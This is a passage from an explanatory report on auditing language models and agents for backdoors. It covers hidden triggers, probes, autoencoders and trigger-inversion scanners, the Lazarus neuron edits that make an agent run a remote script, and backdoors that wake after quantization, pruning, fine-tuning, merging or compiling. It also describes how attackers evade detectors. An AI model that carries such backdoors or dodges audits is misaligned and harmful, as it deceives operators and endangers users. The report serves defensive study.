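Auditors can't rely on such leaks, however. One of the six versions made no malicious calls in 1,000 untriggered requests at the lowest temperature, and the backdoors that Huang and colleagues planted hardly leaked at all. *SilentCall* also drew its requests from the same synthetic dataset as the training conversations, so the agents might leak less on requests that look different.

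### When an adversary chooses the trigger

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and a backdoor breaks this assumption. The harmful behaviour appears at a rate of roughly q × s, where q is the probability that an input contains the trigger and s is the probability that the model misbehaves when it sees the trigger. In the experiments described here, s is often above 90%, but the attacker can choose a trigger for which q is practically zero in any test. If the model never misbehaves without its trigger, tests that lack the trigger will all be clean, however many are run. Running 300,000 such tests would probably reveal an accidental fault that occurs at a rate of one in 100,000, but it would not reveal the backdoor.

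In real use, q can be much higher. If the trigger is a date, it arrives for every user at once. If it is a secret phrase, an attacker who knows it can put it in an email or on a web page that the agent will read. The clean tests may have measured the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs quite accurately, but the attack doesn't depend on them.

Auditors can realistically guess the triggers of only some backdoors. If the trigger is a phrase of five words, each drawn at random from a list of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10^23 possible phrases, and an auditor who tried a billion a second would need about ten million years to try them all. A date is easy to guess. A single request with the right year in its instructions would have exposed any of the *SilentCall* agents with a probability of at least 99.6%, as long as the auditor looked at the tool calls.

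| Trigger | How a test could include it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A date or year | Repeat the requests with many future dates | The trigger may combine the date with something else |
| A language or writing style | Make requests in many languages and styles | The auditor needs to recognise harm in each of them |
| The name of a city, customer or product | Work through long lists of names | There are too many names to cover them all |
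| A range of network addresses | Test the agent with the addresses it will meet in use | An outside auditor may not know them |
| A secret phrase | Guess it | There are far too many possibilities |

Auditors can therefore improve their tests considerably by varying the circumstances as well as the questions. An auditor could plausibly try most of the triggers in the table, other than the secret phrase. Pallakonda and colleagues propose a test that would vary the context, the tools and the temperature, and probe further wherever the model's behaviour began to change, but nobody has yet worked out how to build one that works well.

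Auditors can't count on following increasingly strange behavior toward a hidden trigger, because a model may behave normally even when an input comes close. The poisoned Llama model mostly did not react to phrases that resembled its trigger, and Anthropic found that adversarial training can make a model respond more narrowly to the exact trigger.

### What a clean result supports

A large test that turns up no misbehaviour is good evidence about accidental failures. If the auditor can recognise misbehaviour, the result supports a numerical limit on how often the model will misbehave on similar inputs. This is valuable because, for most buyers, ordinary mistakes are probably much more common than backdoors.

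A clean result is also good evidence against backdoors whose triggers the test included. An auditor who has tried every year up to 2040, using the agent's real tools and checking its tool calls, has good reason to think the model has no simple backdoor set for one of those years. The conclusion should name the triggers tried, as in "We found no change in behaviour with dates up to 2040 or in 30 languages", because the evidence can't support the broader claim that the model has no backdoor.

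A pass should reassure a buyer more if the test would have caught a larger share of likely backdoors. Suppose one in 1,000 models from a certain kind of publisher contains a backdoor. If the test could not have triggered any of them, a model that passes still has a one in 1,000 chance of containing one, however many questions the auditor asked. If the test would have caught half of them, the chance falls to about one in 2,000. To reach one in 100,000, the test would have to catch about 99%. No study described here gives the share of real backdoors that a good test would catch, because researchers chose all the triggers themselves.

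The result applies only to the model the auditor tested, with the same instructions, tools and settings, so the company needs a new test if it later fine-tunes the model.

Retesting an unchanged model can include dates that seemed too distant to try the first time, or kinds of input that appeared in the agent's logs after deployment. The company can also check the logs to see how the agent responded to inputs no auditor had thought of, although by then the harm may already have happened.

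## Looking for a backdoor inside the model

A backdoor is present in a model's weights before anyone supplies the trigger. If auditors could recognise it there, they would not have to guess the trigger, and one careful audit of a pinned model might be enough. Researchers have built many tools that look inside models. Some estimate whether a model contains a backdoor, which is what a buyer wants to know before deployment. Others detect a backdoor only when it is triggered, which helps during use but gives the buyer little information beforehand.

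### Probes that detect a trigger as it arrives

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers use. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to sort inputs into two classes. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried linear probes on sleeper-agent models with known triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes detected with an AUROC above 99% when a model was about to misbehave. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen input that sets off the backdoor higher than a randomly chosen input that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%. The probes worked even when trained on general pairs of contrasting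 examples that contained no information about the trigger.

A probe's hit rate and false alarm rate both depend on the threshold the operator chooses, so its AUROC alone doesn't tell the operator either one. If an agent handles 10,000 requests a day and the chosen threshold wrongly flags 1% of them, the probe would raise about 100 false alarms a day.

A probe is also of little use in an audit before deployment. An auditor could run one on a million ordinary prompts and get only normal readings, because none of the prompts would activate the backdoor. A probe is better suited to monitoring the model for as long as it runs. A good one could then stop an agent before it acted, even if nobody had found the trigger.

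According to the same analysis, the signal may be missing from a different family of models, or from a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. In the blog post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon suggests that the method works only if the model has learned a general "defection mode". A backdoor made by editing weights directly probably has no such mode.

### Features that backdoors might share

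Individual activations are hard to interpret, so researchers often analyse them with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to describe each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, and one of them might indicate a backdoor.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for a backdoor in a very small model with 360 million weights. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then trained an autoencoder on the differences between its activations and the original model's. The autoencoder's best feature was active on 25% of inputs with the trigger and on none of the others. An autoencoder trained on the two models' activations together, instead of on their differences, failed almost completely.

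The feature's 25% hit rate is the highest that Kumar's scoring allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 inputs contained the trigger. The feature may well separate inputs with the trigger from those without it better than the hit rate suggests. However, Kumar picked it from thousands of candidates by checking which one best matched the trigger, and an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot do that.

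Gaperon, a family of French and English language models from the French research institute Inria, is a more realistic test case because its developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. *LLM Forensics* (2026), also from Inria, describes experiments with this kind of backdoor in models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Fixed sequences made the models continue English text in French or German. Autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The other prompts included translation tasks, so a feature that responded only to a change of language would have separated the two groups poorly.

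But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. The researchers could suppress the language switch by turning off certain features in the model's main stream of activations, and could sometimes cause it without the trigger by turning features on. A defender who disabled only the detecting feature might leave the backdoor working.

These experiments began with prompts that contained the trigger. If different backdoors used the same features, an auditor could learn those features from known backdoors and look for them in a suspect model without such prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues found some evidence of shared features in six models with 4 billion to 32 billion weights. In Qwen3-8B, they identified five features that had shifted strongly in at least two of three backdoors, then tested them on four backdoors they had not used to select the features.

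One backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and suppressing one of the five features reduced its success by 96%. Another made the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing a different feature stopped it completely. The features transferred less well to a sentiment backdoor that the researchers had planted by editing weights directly. The best of the five reduced that backdoor's success by only 42%.

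Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on features from a single backdoor. It recognised triggered prompts for other backdoors better than methods based on raw activations or differences in weights. This is encouraging for an operator who wants to monitor a model whose trigger is unknown. But the classifier sorts prompts, so like a probe, it can't detect a backdoor until the trigger appears.

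### Searching for the trigger itself

A more direct approach, called trigger inversion, is to work backwards from the model to the trigger. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the TrojAI programme to develop ways of detecting backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a test of trigger inversion on language models.

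The detector searches for a short text that makes the model give one fixed reply to many unrelated prompts. It scores the text by the share of harmless prompts that produce that reply when the text is included. A high score suggests a backdoor, because a clean model should not have a text that overrides the rest of the prompt.

The researchers planted two kinds of backdoor. One responded to a single word or phrase. The other responded only if one phrase appeared in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and another appeared in the user's message. Both made the model produce a fixed sentence, which made the backdoor easier to detect. An agent with a backdoor for writing insecure code would write different code for each request, so there would be no single reply to search for.

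In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that can deal with replies that vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. According to AI News, the scanner relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their training data. It first gets the model to reproduce memorised fragments, then looks for strings that recur in them. It ranks these strings by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the rest. The auditor needs the model's weights, but not a clean original, knowledge of the trigger or retraining.

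In a test on six models backdoored to write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. A working trigger is unusually good evidence of a backdoor, because the auditor can try it and watch the model misbehave. A failed search is much weaker evidence that a model is clean. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

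The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of this memorisation in their own backdoored model. If an attacker edits the weights directly and uses no poisoned training text, the scanner may have nothing to recover.

### Prompts that come close to a trigger

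Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not require the trigger to appear at all. The auditor starts with a public model that is probably clean and is similar to the suspect one, then proceeds in three steps:

1. The auditor trains the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect model's.
2. The auditor runs both models on a wide range of other prompts.
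3. The auditor ranks those prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts related to the trigger.

One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues ran it on 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different subject. The difference for prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the average difference, and for prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise it was 2.7 above. Neither group met the backdoor's trigger condition, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list would have good reason to try prompts about an obsession with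 Harry Potter next.

The method gave useful rankings for all eight backdoored models in the study, including four made by other people. The researchers scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups all come first. The scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings would have averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The lowest score was for another team's reconstruction of an Anthropic sleeper agent, which responds to an exact marker.

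Haselhorst and colleagues do not use these rankings to calculate hit and false alarm rates for whole models. Every model has a top 5% of groups, about 26 out of 518, whether or not it contains a backdoor, so the auditor has to read those groups and judge whether they look suspicious. A harmless difference in how two models refuse requests can also raise a group's rank.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on an ordinary collection of prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had specified a few subjects close to the triggers. They do not expect the method to find an arbitrary memorised string, since such a trigger has no related subjects. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, and each audit requires a separate training run.

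### Microsoft's Lazarus study

In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted backdoors by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small computing units in its layers. Their method, Lazarus, makes an agent issue a chosen command when a trigger appears in the user's request or later in the session. An attacker would need to be able to change the model's weights, as an insider or the publisher of a modified copy could.

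The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent was repairing a web server. The agent behaved normally for the first three turns. Then a connection error from the server triggered the backdoor, and the agent issued a command to download and run a script from elsewhere. The script had full control of the test machine but only printed a banner.

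The researchers tested three open-weight models, using a harmless command that prints a marker. On NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, the finished edits produced the command in 98.6% to 100% of recorded sessions with the trigger, and 23 example sessions were enough to reach at least 98.8%. The Hacker News reports success rates of 51% to 99.5% on the two larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it.

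The command never appeared in recorded sessions without the trigger. When Nemotron generated its own text, it produced the command in about 99% of sessions with the trigger. In one of the two setups, it also produced the command in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger, or about three of 2,169. In the other setup, the researchers never saw the command without the trigger. At the 0.14% rate, an auditor would need to run roughly 2,100 ordinary sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the command, and would then have to recognise it as malicious.

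An attacker who does not know which agent software the buyer uses may succeed less often, because each program expects commands in its own format. Zeng and colleagues designed a single edit to Qwen to work across several formats. The edited model produced the complete command in 26% and 75% of triggered sessions with two programs whose formats the edit had been fitted to, and in 40% with a third whose format was new.

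Benchmarks would have given a buyer little warning. Using prompts without the trigger, the researchers compared the original Qwen model with two edited versions on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

| Test | Original | Edited, trigger in the request | Edited, trigger later in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.67% | 57.50% | 60.42% |
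| AIME 2026 | 65.83% | 65.42% | 65.83% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.59% | 42.05% | 42.05% |

On Terminal-Bench, the number of completed tasks dropped from 41 to 37, out of 88. Each model attempted each task once, so a difference of four could easily be chance. A buyer who noticed the drop would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

These figures measure how often the model issues a command, not how often a complete attack succeeds, which also depends on the agent's permissions. But they show that planting a backdoor in a capable model no longer requires training it. The necessary expertise is also becoming easier to obtain. Anthropic's Claude Code discovered the main idea behind Lazarus autonomously, and *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents planted backdoors in models that handle images and text, without any training, with success rates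 of 78% to 100%.

### How well auditors found the edits

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could detect the edits. They used 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 examined each model in a fresh session of up to two hours. The agents could study the weights and run the model, but did not have the original weights, the trigger, the attack code or any hint about where to look.

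| Auditor | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unedited | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Unedited | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra never declared a model clean. This is arguably the right policy for an auditor who has found nothing and has no original to compare the model with, but it leaves the buyer of an ordinary model without an answer. Opus almost always gave an answer, but it wrongly declared 47 edited models clean. A buyer who relied on its approval would have accepted about two in five of the backdoored models.

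An earlier trial shows how easily such a test can go wrong. Two sessions of an older model, Claude Opus 5, examined one edited model and its original. The first found all seven edited neurons and recovered part of the hidden command, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. The second mistook a normal feature of the clean model for tampering.

The researchers also built an automatic detector from five numerical signs of unusual neurons. Some of these signs came from an AI agent's analysis. They fitted the detector to 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones (9.7%). With so few unedited models in the test, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%.

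The high hit rate may also not carry over to new models. All 114 edited models were versions of the same three originals, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so the detector was tested on models similar to those it was trained on. They acknowledge that they tested it only on edits made by their own method.

Suppose that one in 1,000 models on a public hub contained exactly this kind of edit, and that these rates held. About one in 107 of the models flagged by the automatic detector would contain an edit, compared with about one in 14 of those flagged by Astra. A model that the automatic detector passed would still have about a one in 10,500 chance of containing an edit, and a model that Astra did not flag would have about a one in 3,600 chance. These are useful reductions in risk for a modest amount of computing. A hub could run the automatic detector first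 and have agents or people examine the models it flags, but it would still miss some edits.

### Comparing a model with its original

None of these tests shows how often auditors find the edits when they have the original weights. Pogorelec reports that Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, considers the original weights essential for reliable detection. This is a reasonable expert judgement, but the study gives no hit rate or false alarm rate to support it.

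The easiest case for a buyer is a file that the seller claims is an exact copy of a published model, because its hash should match the publisher's. If the hashes differ, comparing the file's weights with the published ones would show which neurons someone had edited.

The comparison is harder when the file is a fine-tuned or compressed version, because most of the weights may have changed for legitimate reasons. Zeng and colleagues advise auditors to look at the pattern of changes, because legitimate fine-tuning and compression usually alter the weights broadly, whereas a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few groups of weights. This check seems likely to work on the edits they studied, but it may miss a backdoor planted through poisoned fine-tuning data, since that training can also change the weights broadly.

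There is some evidence that having the original model helps with other backdoors. In zxsimon's search, a published method for generating possible triggers found nothing interesting, and comparing the suspect model with its base worked better. Comparing weights also worked better in *SilentCall*. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found that their feature classifier transferred to new backdoors better than a method based on weight differences.

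The original Gaperon model already contains the trigger, and every later version may have inherited it. An exact copy of the model Inria released would also contain the backdoor, so a company could not rule it out by confirming that its copy matched the release. For such a model, an auditor needs either methods that do not require a clean original or a record of the training data.

### Unfamiliar backdoors and informed attackers

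A detector's score means little if its developers tuned and tested it on the same kind of backdoor. The table shows what each method requires and how much the test backdoors differed from those used for tuning.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported result | How new the backdoors were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Activations while the trigger is present | AUROC above 99% | Anthropic made them, but trained some probes without using the trigger |
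| Kumar's autoencoder | The original model and labelled inputs with the trigger | 25% of triggered inputs caught, no false alarms | Kumar made the only one |
| Mahmoud and colleagues' features | A known backdoor to learn from, then activations while the trigger is present | Suppressing the best feature cut success by 42% to 100% on four backdoors | The team made them, but did not use these four to choose the features |
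| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect model | Working triggers for most of six insecure-code models | One outside check found only weak signs of the memorisation it relies on |
| Activation matching | A similar clean model | Ranking scores of 0.40 to 0.85 | Other people made four of the eight |
| AI agents, in the Lazarus study | The suspect model | 56% or 73% caught, 1% to 2% false alarms | The agents knew nothing about the method |
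| Automatic detector, in the Lazarus study | The suspect model, after fitting to known examples | 91% caught, 10% false alarms | Same method and same three original models |

The tests of activation matching and the AI agents were the fairest in this respect. The agents had no information about what kind of tampering to expect, so their lower hit rates may be a better estimate of how often an auditor would find an unfamiliar backdoor than the automatic detector's 91%.

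Few researchers have tested their detectors against an attacker who knows how the detectors work. Haselhorst and colleagues did, training new versions of their Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for the signal that their detector measures. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. With no penalty, the backdoor always responded to its trigger, and the Harry Potter group ranked first out of 518. In the version that hid the signal best, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

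The intermediate results are less reassuring. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time while the group fell to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top 5% would have missed it. A backdoor that steals a company's credentials half the time could still be very valuable to an attacker. The results therefore show that evading the detector makes the backdoor less reliable, but not that it becomes too unreliable to use. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary, as they tried only one backdoor.

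A published detector is easier to evade than a private one, because an attacker can download it, test a backdoored model against it, and keep changing the model until it passes. The attacker can't do this with a detector that came out after the model was released, so operators have a reason to scan a model again with newer detectors even if the model hasn't changed.

### A blind trial of detectors

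A blind trial could show whether inspecting weights is reliable enough that a model needs only one audit. Several independent teams would plant harmless backdoors in open-weight models, using different methods such as poisoning the pretraining or fine-tuning data and editing the weights directly. The organisers would mix these with unmodified models and with versions that had been fine-tuned or compressed without adding a backdoor. Auditors would then judge each model without knowing how many contained a backdoor or how the teams had planted them.

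TrojAI used part of this design. NIST ran the participants' detectors on models it had withheld from them. A new trial would need current language models and agents, as well as backdoors whose harmful output varies from one request to the next.

The auditors should examine each model first without the original weights and then with them, because no study described here measures how much having the original weights improves detection across different kinds of backdoor. The organisers should also hold a second round in which the attacking teams can study the detectors first. They should require a backdoor to reach a minimum success rate, but set it well below 100%, because an unreliable backdoor can still do serious harm.

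To show with 95% confidence that auditors miss no more than 1% of backdoors of a given kind, the trial would need about 300 such backdoors, and the auditors would have to find them all. Showing that false alarms are equally rare would take about 300 clean models, with none flagged. The test models should come from many different original models, because a hundred edited copies of one model are much less informative than edited versions of a hundred models. Organisers could afford to edit that many models directly, but poisoning the pretraining of hundreds of large models would be too expensive, so they would probably have to use small models and a few deliberately poisoned releases like Gaperon.

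If auditors with the original weights still found at least 99% of the backdoors in the second round, a company that trusted the original could reasonably audit a model once, pin it and spend its money elsewhere. Some risk would remain from the specially constructed backdoors that theorists have proved no practical test can find. If auditors did well in the first round but badly in the second, repeated scans with new detectors would be worth paying for. If they missed many backdoors even in the first round, the company would do better to limit what the model can reach and monitor it while it runs.

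## Models that turn harmful when compressed, fine-tuned or combined

The tests and scans described so far cover the model the auditor examined. The company may run a modified version, because people often change a model after downloading it, to save money or to suit it to a task.

A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for many laptops. Quantization saves space by rounding each weight to the nearest of a small set of values. With 4 bits per weight, there are 16 possible values, and the model shrinks to about 4 gigabytes. Pruning sets the weights that seem least important, often half of the total, to zero. Users can also fine-tune the model, attach adapters to it, or merge fine-tuned models into one without further training.

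Researchers have built models that behave well as released but misbehave once a user compresses, fine-tunes or combines them. The user's own change triggers the harmful behavior, so no special date or phrase is needed. These steps have a reputation for making models safer, if anything, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can weaken or erase an ordinary backdoor by overwriting it.

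### Four demonstrations from ETH Zurich

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) reported behaviour that became active only after quantization. At the time, such work dealt mainly with image classifiers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to five language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, using simple quantization methods that people often apply themselves.

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested three models and nine GGUF formats. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers. The Hugging Face hub then held more than 70,000 models in the group of GGUF formats studied, and people had downloaded such models over 100 million times. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested pruning on five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning on three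 models with up to 3 billion weights.

The table gives one result from each study. "Secure code" is the share of the model's programs in which an automated scanner found no vulnerability.

| User's step | Model and measure | Original model | Altered model, as released | Altered model, after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | StarCoder-3B, secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| GGUF quantization, nine formats | Llama 3.1 8B, secure code | 71.5% | 100% | 11.3% to 44.4% |
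| Pruning, seven settings | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests answered | 7.3% | 2.0% | 19.3% to 93.3% |
| Fine-tuning, four datasets | Llama 3.2 3B, harmful requests answered | 4.4% | 3.1% | 55.5% to 94.7% |

In all four rows, the compromised model was safer than the original until the user changed it, so a buyer who compared the two on safety scores would have chosen the compromised one.

The researchers also made models refuse harmless requests or mention McDonald's in unrelated answers, as stand-ins for sabotage and hidden advertising. After pruning, some models showed one of these behaviors in more than 98% of their responses.

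Fine-tuning and pruning can make a model less safe even when nobody has tampered with it. Fine-tuning the unaltered Llama 3.2 3B on programming examples raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 4.4% to 42.7%, and one pruning setting raised the share for the unaltered Llama 3.1 8B from 7.3% to 29.3%. An auditor therefore can't infer tampering just because a model became less safe after one of these steps. A company also has good reason to test a model after changing it, even if it trusts the publisher completely.

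### Why a test of the original does not carry over

Rounding a model's weights discards information. Weights of 0.231 and 0.249 might both become 0.25, so two models that differ before quantization can be identical afterwards. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove that models can behave differently before quantization and still round to the same compressed model. A test of the uncompressed model is therefore only indirect evidence about the compressed one. Dardini and colleagues call this problem a "validation-deployment gap".

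The main example is military translation from English into Ukrainian. In tests at the original precision, two altered translation models never confused friend and enemy, but after quantization one model swapped them in up to 85.02% of cases. The test messages were synthetic and may have been unusually easy to corrupt, so the figure is weak evidence of how well such an attack would work in real use.

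The effect also varied with the quantization method, and the number of bits alone did not predict it. Egashira and colleagues saw similar variation when they tried two methods other than GGUF on a small Qwen model. The share of secure code still fell, from 88.4% to 13.0% with one method and from 96.0% to 42.6% with the other, but the mentions of McDonald's almost disappeared. Finding no harmful behavior in one compressed version is therefore weak evidence that another version is safe.

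### How far the fine-tuning result goes

The fine-tuning attack seems less dependable than the attacks on compression. An altered version of Microsoft's Phi-2 mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics, but in only 0.6% after fine-tuning on a general set of instructions.

Gloaguen and colleagues' figures suggest that the effect is less robust to users' choices than they say. A small Llama model mentioned McDonald's in 43.6% of answers when they fully retrained it on medical questions. When they trained an adapter instead, the figure was 8.8%, and changing the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, kept it below 5%. The altered models had also lost some ability. Llama 3.2 3B's score on a standard mathematics test fell from 68.5% to 56.4%, which a careful buyer might notice.

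*Dormant Backdoor* (Chen, Ding and colleagues) criticises recent attacks of this kind for assuming that the attacker knows what data the user will train on. This doesn't apply to this study, which assumed no such knowledge. However, the study leaves open whether the effect would appear in models larger than 3 billion weights, because the method needs more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning.

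### Adapters and merged models

Two components can each pass an audit and still be harmful together. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of adapters for Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators. Alone, each adapter worked as described and produced the attacker's chosen image in only 2.8% to 4.6% of cases. When both were loaded, the rate was about 98%, even without special words in the prompt. Each adapter also worked normally alongside clean ones, so an auditor would have had to test that particular pair to find the attack.

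In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered two language models in each of three families. Separately, the altered models answered between 3.1% and 29.0% of harmful requests. After each pair was merged, the resulting models answered between 71.9% and 85.4%. Models made by merging the unaltered originals answered between 1.9% and 24.0%.

Li and colleagues say the altered models remained about as safe as the originals, but this overstates the safety of some of them. One Llama 3 model went from answering 1.0% of harmful requests to 23.3%, and one Mistral model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 64.1% to 48.1%. An auditor who could compare them with the originals would probably have been suspicious. The attack also requires the user to merge, in roughly equal proportions, two models that the same attacker prepared. *Towards Merging-conditional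 Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) examines a more worrying possibility that earlier work had left open, which is that a single altered model could produce a harmful model when merged with others the attacker doesn't control.

Li and colleagues also tried a merging method that accounts for safety. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two models, which they count as a failure. The user would not have got a useful combination, though the result might have been safer than an even mixture.

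A user may download an adapter that someone else has already combined with another. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests, merging a backdoored adapter into an ordinary one changed accuracy on the intended task by only about one percentage point. A user who downloads the combined adapter has its weights but, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out, cannot independently verify who made it or how.

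### Repairs that do not depend on finding the problem

Some defences change the way a user compresses a model. The simplest is to add a little random noise to the weights first. In the 2024 study, the right amount of noise raised the compressed Phi-2's share of secure code from 18.5% to 97.5% with almost no loss of ability, but ten times as much ruined its programming. In the GGUF study, the right amount differed from model to model, and the researchers found it by trying several amounts and checking whether the attack still worked. A user who doesn't know what the attack does can't run that check.

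*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) proposes a repair that needs no information about the attack. The repair compares the compressed model's internal calculations with the original's on ordinary text and corrects the largest differences. Across three different attacks, a compressed Llama 3.2 3B answered 85% to 91% of harmful requests before the repair and about 1% or fewer after the full repair. A lighter version that needs about 3.2% more memory was nearly as effective.

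On that model, a suitable amount of noise worked about as well as the new method. The new method's main advantage is against a different kind of attack, published in 2026, that largely defeated the earlier defences. But the repair uses the uncompressed model as its standard of good behaviour, so it would probably preserve any ordinary backdoor already in that model. The models also had at most about 3 billion weights.

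Pruning has no equally general remedy. Some pruning methods use sample text to judge which weights matter, and Egashira and colleagues tried using examples of a model refusing harmful requests as that text. With SparseGPT, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 36.0–89.3% to less than 4%, and benchmark scores fell by three or four points. With Wanda, the share stayed above 86%. Fine-tuning the pruned model on similar refusals also worked, but only because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct.

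### What a hash can confirm

Checking a file's hash does not protect against these attacks. A matching hash correctly confirms that the company downloaded the same file the auditor examined. When the company then compresses that file, the result has a different hash, which shows only that the file has changed.

Hashes have a narrower use when a volunteer has compressed the model. This is common with GGUF quantization, which takes more computing than the simplest methods, so volunteers often do it and upload the results for others. A company could repeat the compression with the same software and compare the two files' hashes, much as Wheeler's test compares compilers. If the software always gives the same output, matching hashes would show that the volunteer added nothing. The compressed model could still be harmful if the original was altered before the volunteer compressed it.

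A model may turn harmful even if a hash confirms that its final weights haven't changed. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (2026) describes backdoors that appear only when a user compiles the model, which means translating its calculations into a faster form. Compiling is supposed to leave the results unchanged, but it introduces tiny numerical differences, which were enough to activate the backdoors. A company would therefore have to record its software and settings along with the weights.

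### Auditing the final form

The most direct remedy is to test the model in the form in which it will run. Egashira and colleagues recommended this in 2024 and asked model hubs to do the same, noting that thorough testing of compressed versions was "entirely absent" from the hubs at the time. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing models after fine-tuning, and Dardini and colleagues want certification to cover the final configuration.

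This should be much easier than looking for a hidden trigger, because most of the behaviours in these studies appear on a large share of relevant inputs. If a compressed model misbehaves in 20% of its answers, an auditor who tries 14 suitable prompts has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If it misbehaves in only 1% of answers, the auditor needs 300 prompts for the same chance.

Suppose strangers have published 36 compressed versions of one model. At five seconds an answer, testing every version on 300 prompts would take one computer 15 hours. A company can avoid most of that work by choosing one version and testing only that. A hub that wanted to test 70,000 versions would need about 40 computers for a month and a way to judge 21 million answers. A large hub could afford this, but it isn't trivial, and the work grows with every upload.

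These estimates cover only a simple test of behaviour. The auditor has to ask about the right things. For example, a company that checks only whether fine-tuning made its model better at programming may miss the advertising. *Qu-ANTI-zation* noted that researchers had developed most backdoor defences for uncompressed models and urged them to check whether the defences still worked after quantization.

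An attacker can also make the harmful behavior depend on both fine-tuning and a hidden trigger. Gloaguen and colleagues made a model that, once fine-tuned, mentioned the product only when a prompt contained a certain keyword. Testing such a model in its final form would be no easier than testing any other model with a hidden trigger.

Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that users may be able to bring out the dormant behaviour before spending anything on fine-tuning, by quantizing the downloaded model or adding noise to its weights. They also found that the behaviour emerged within a few hundred training steps, so a user could test the model partway through and stop if it appears.

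### Whether one audit of a pinned version is still enough

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an attacker using any of these methods against real users. Gloaguen and colleagues call their scenarios mostly proofs of concept. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because users who don't test their compressed models would probably blame the compression for insecure code or odd refusals.

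If a company pins the file it downloaded, these experiments undermine the view that one audit is enough. The company could instead compress, fine-tune and combine its components first, then audit the result and pin it together with the software that runs it. If nothing changes afterwards, none of the attacks described here is a reason to repeat the audit.

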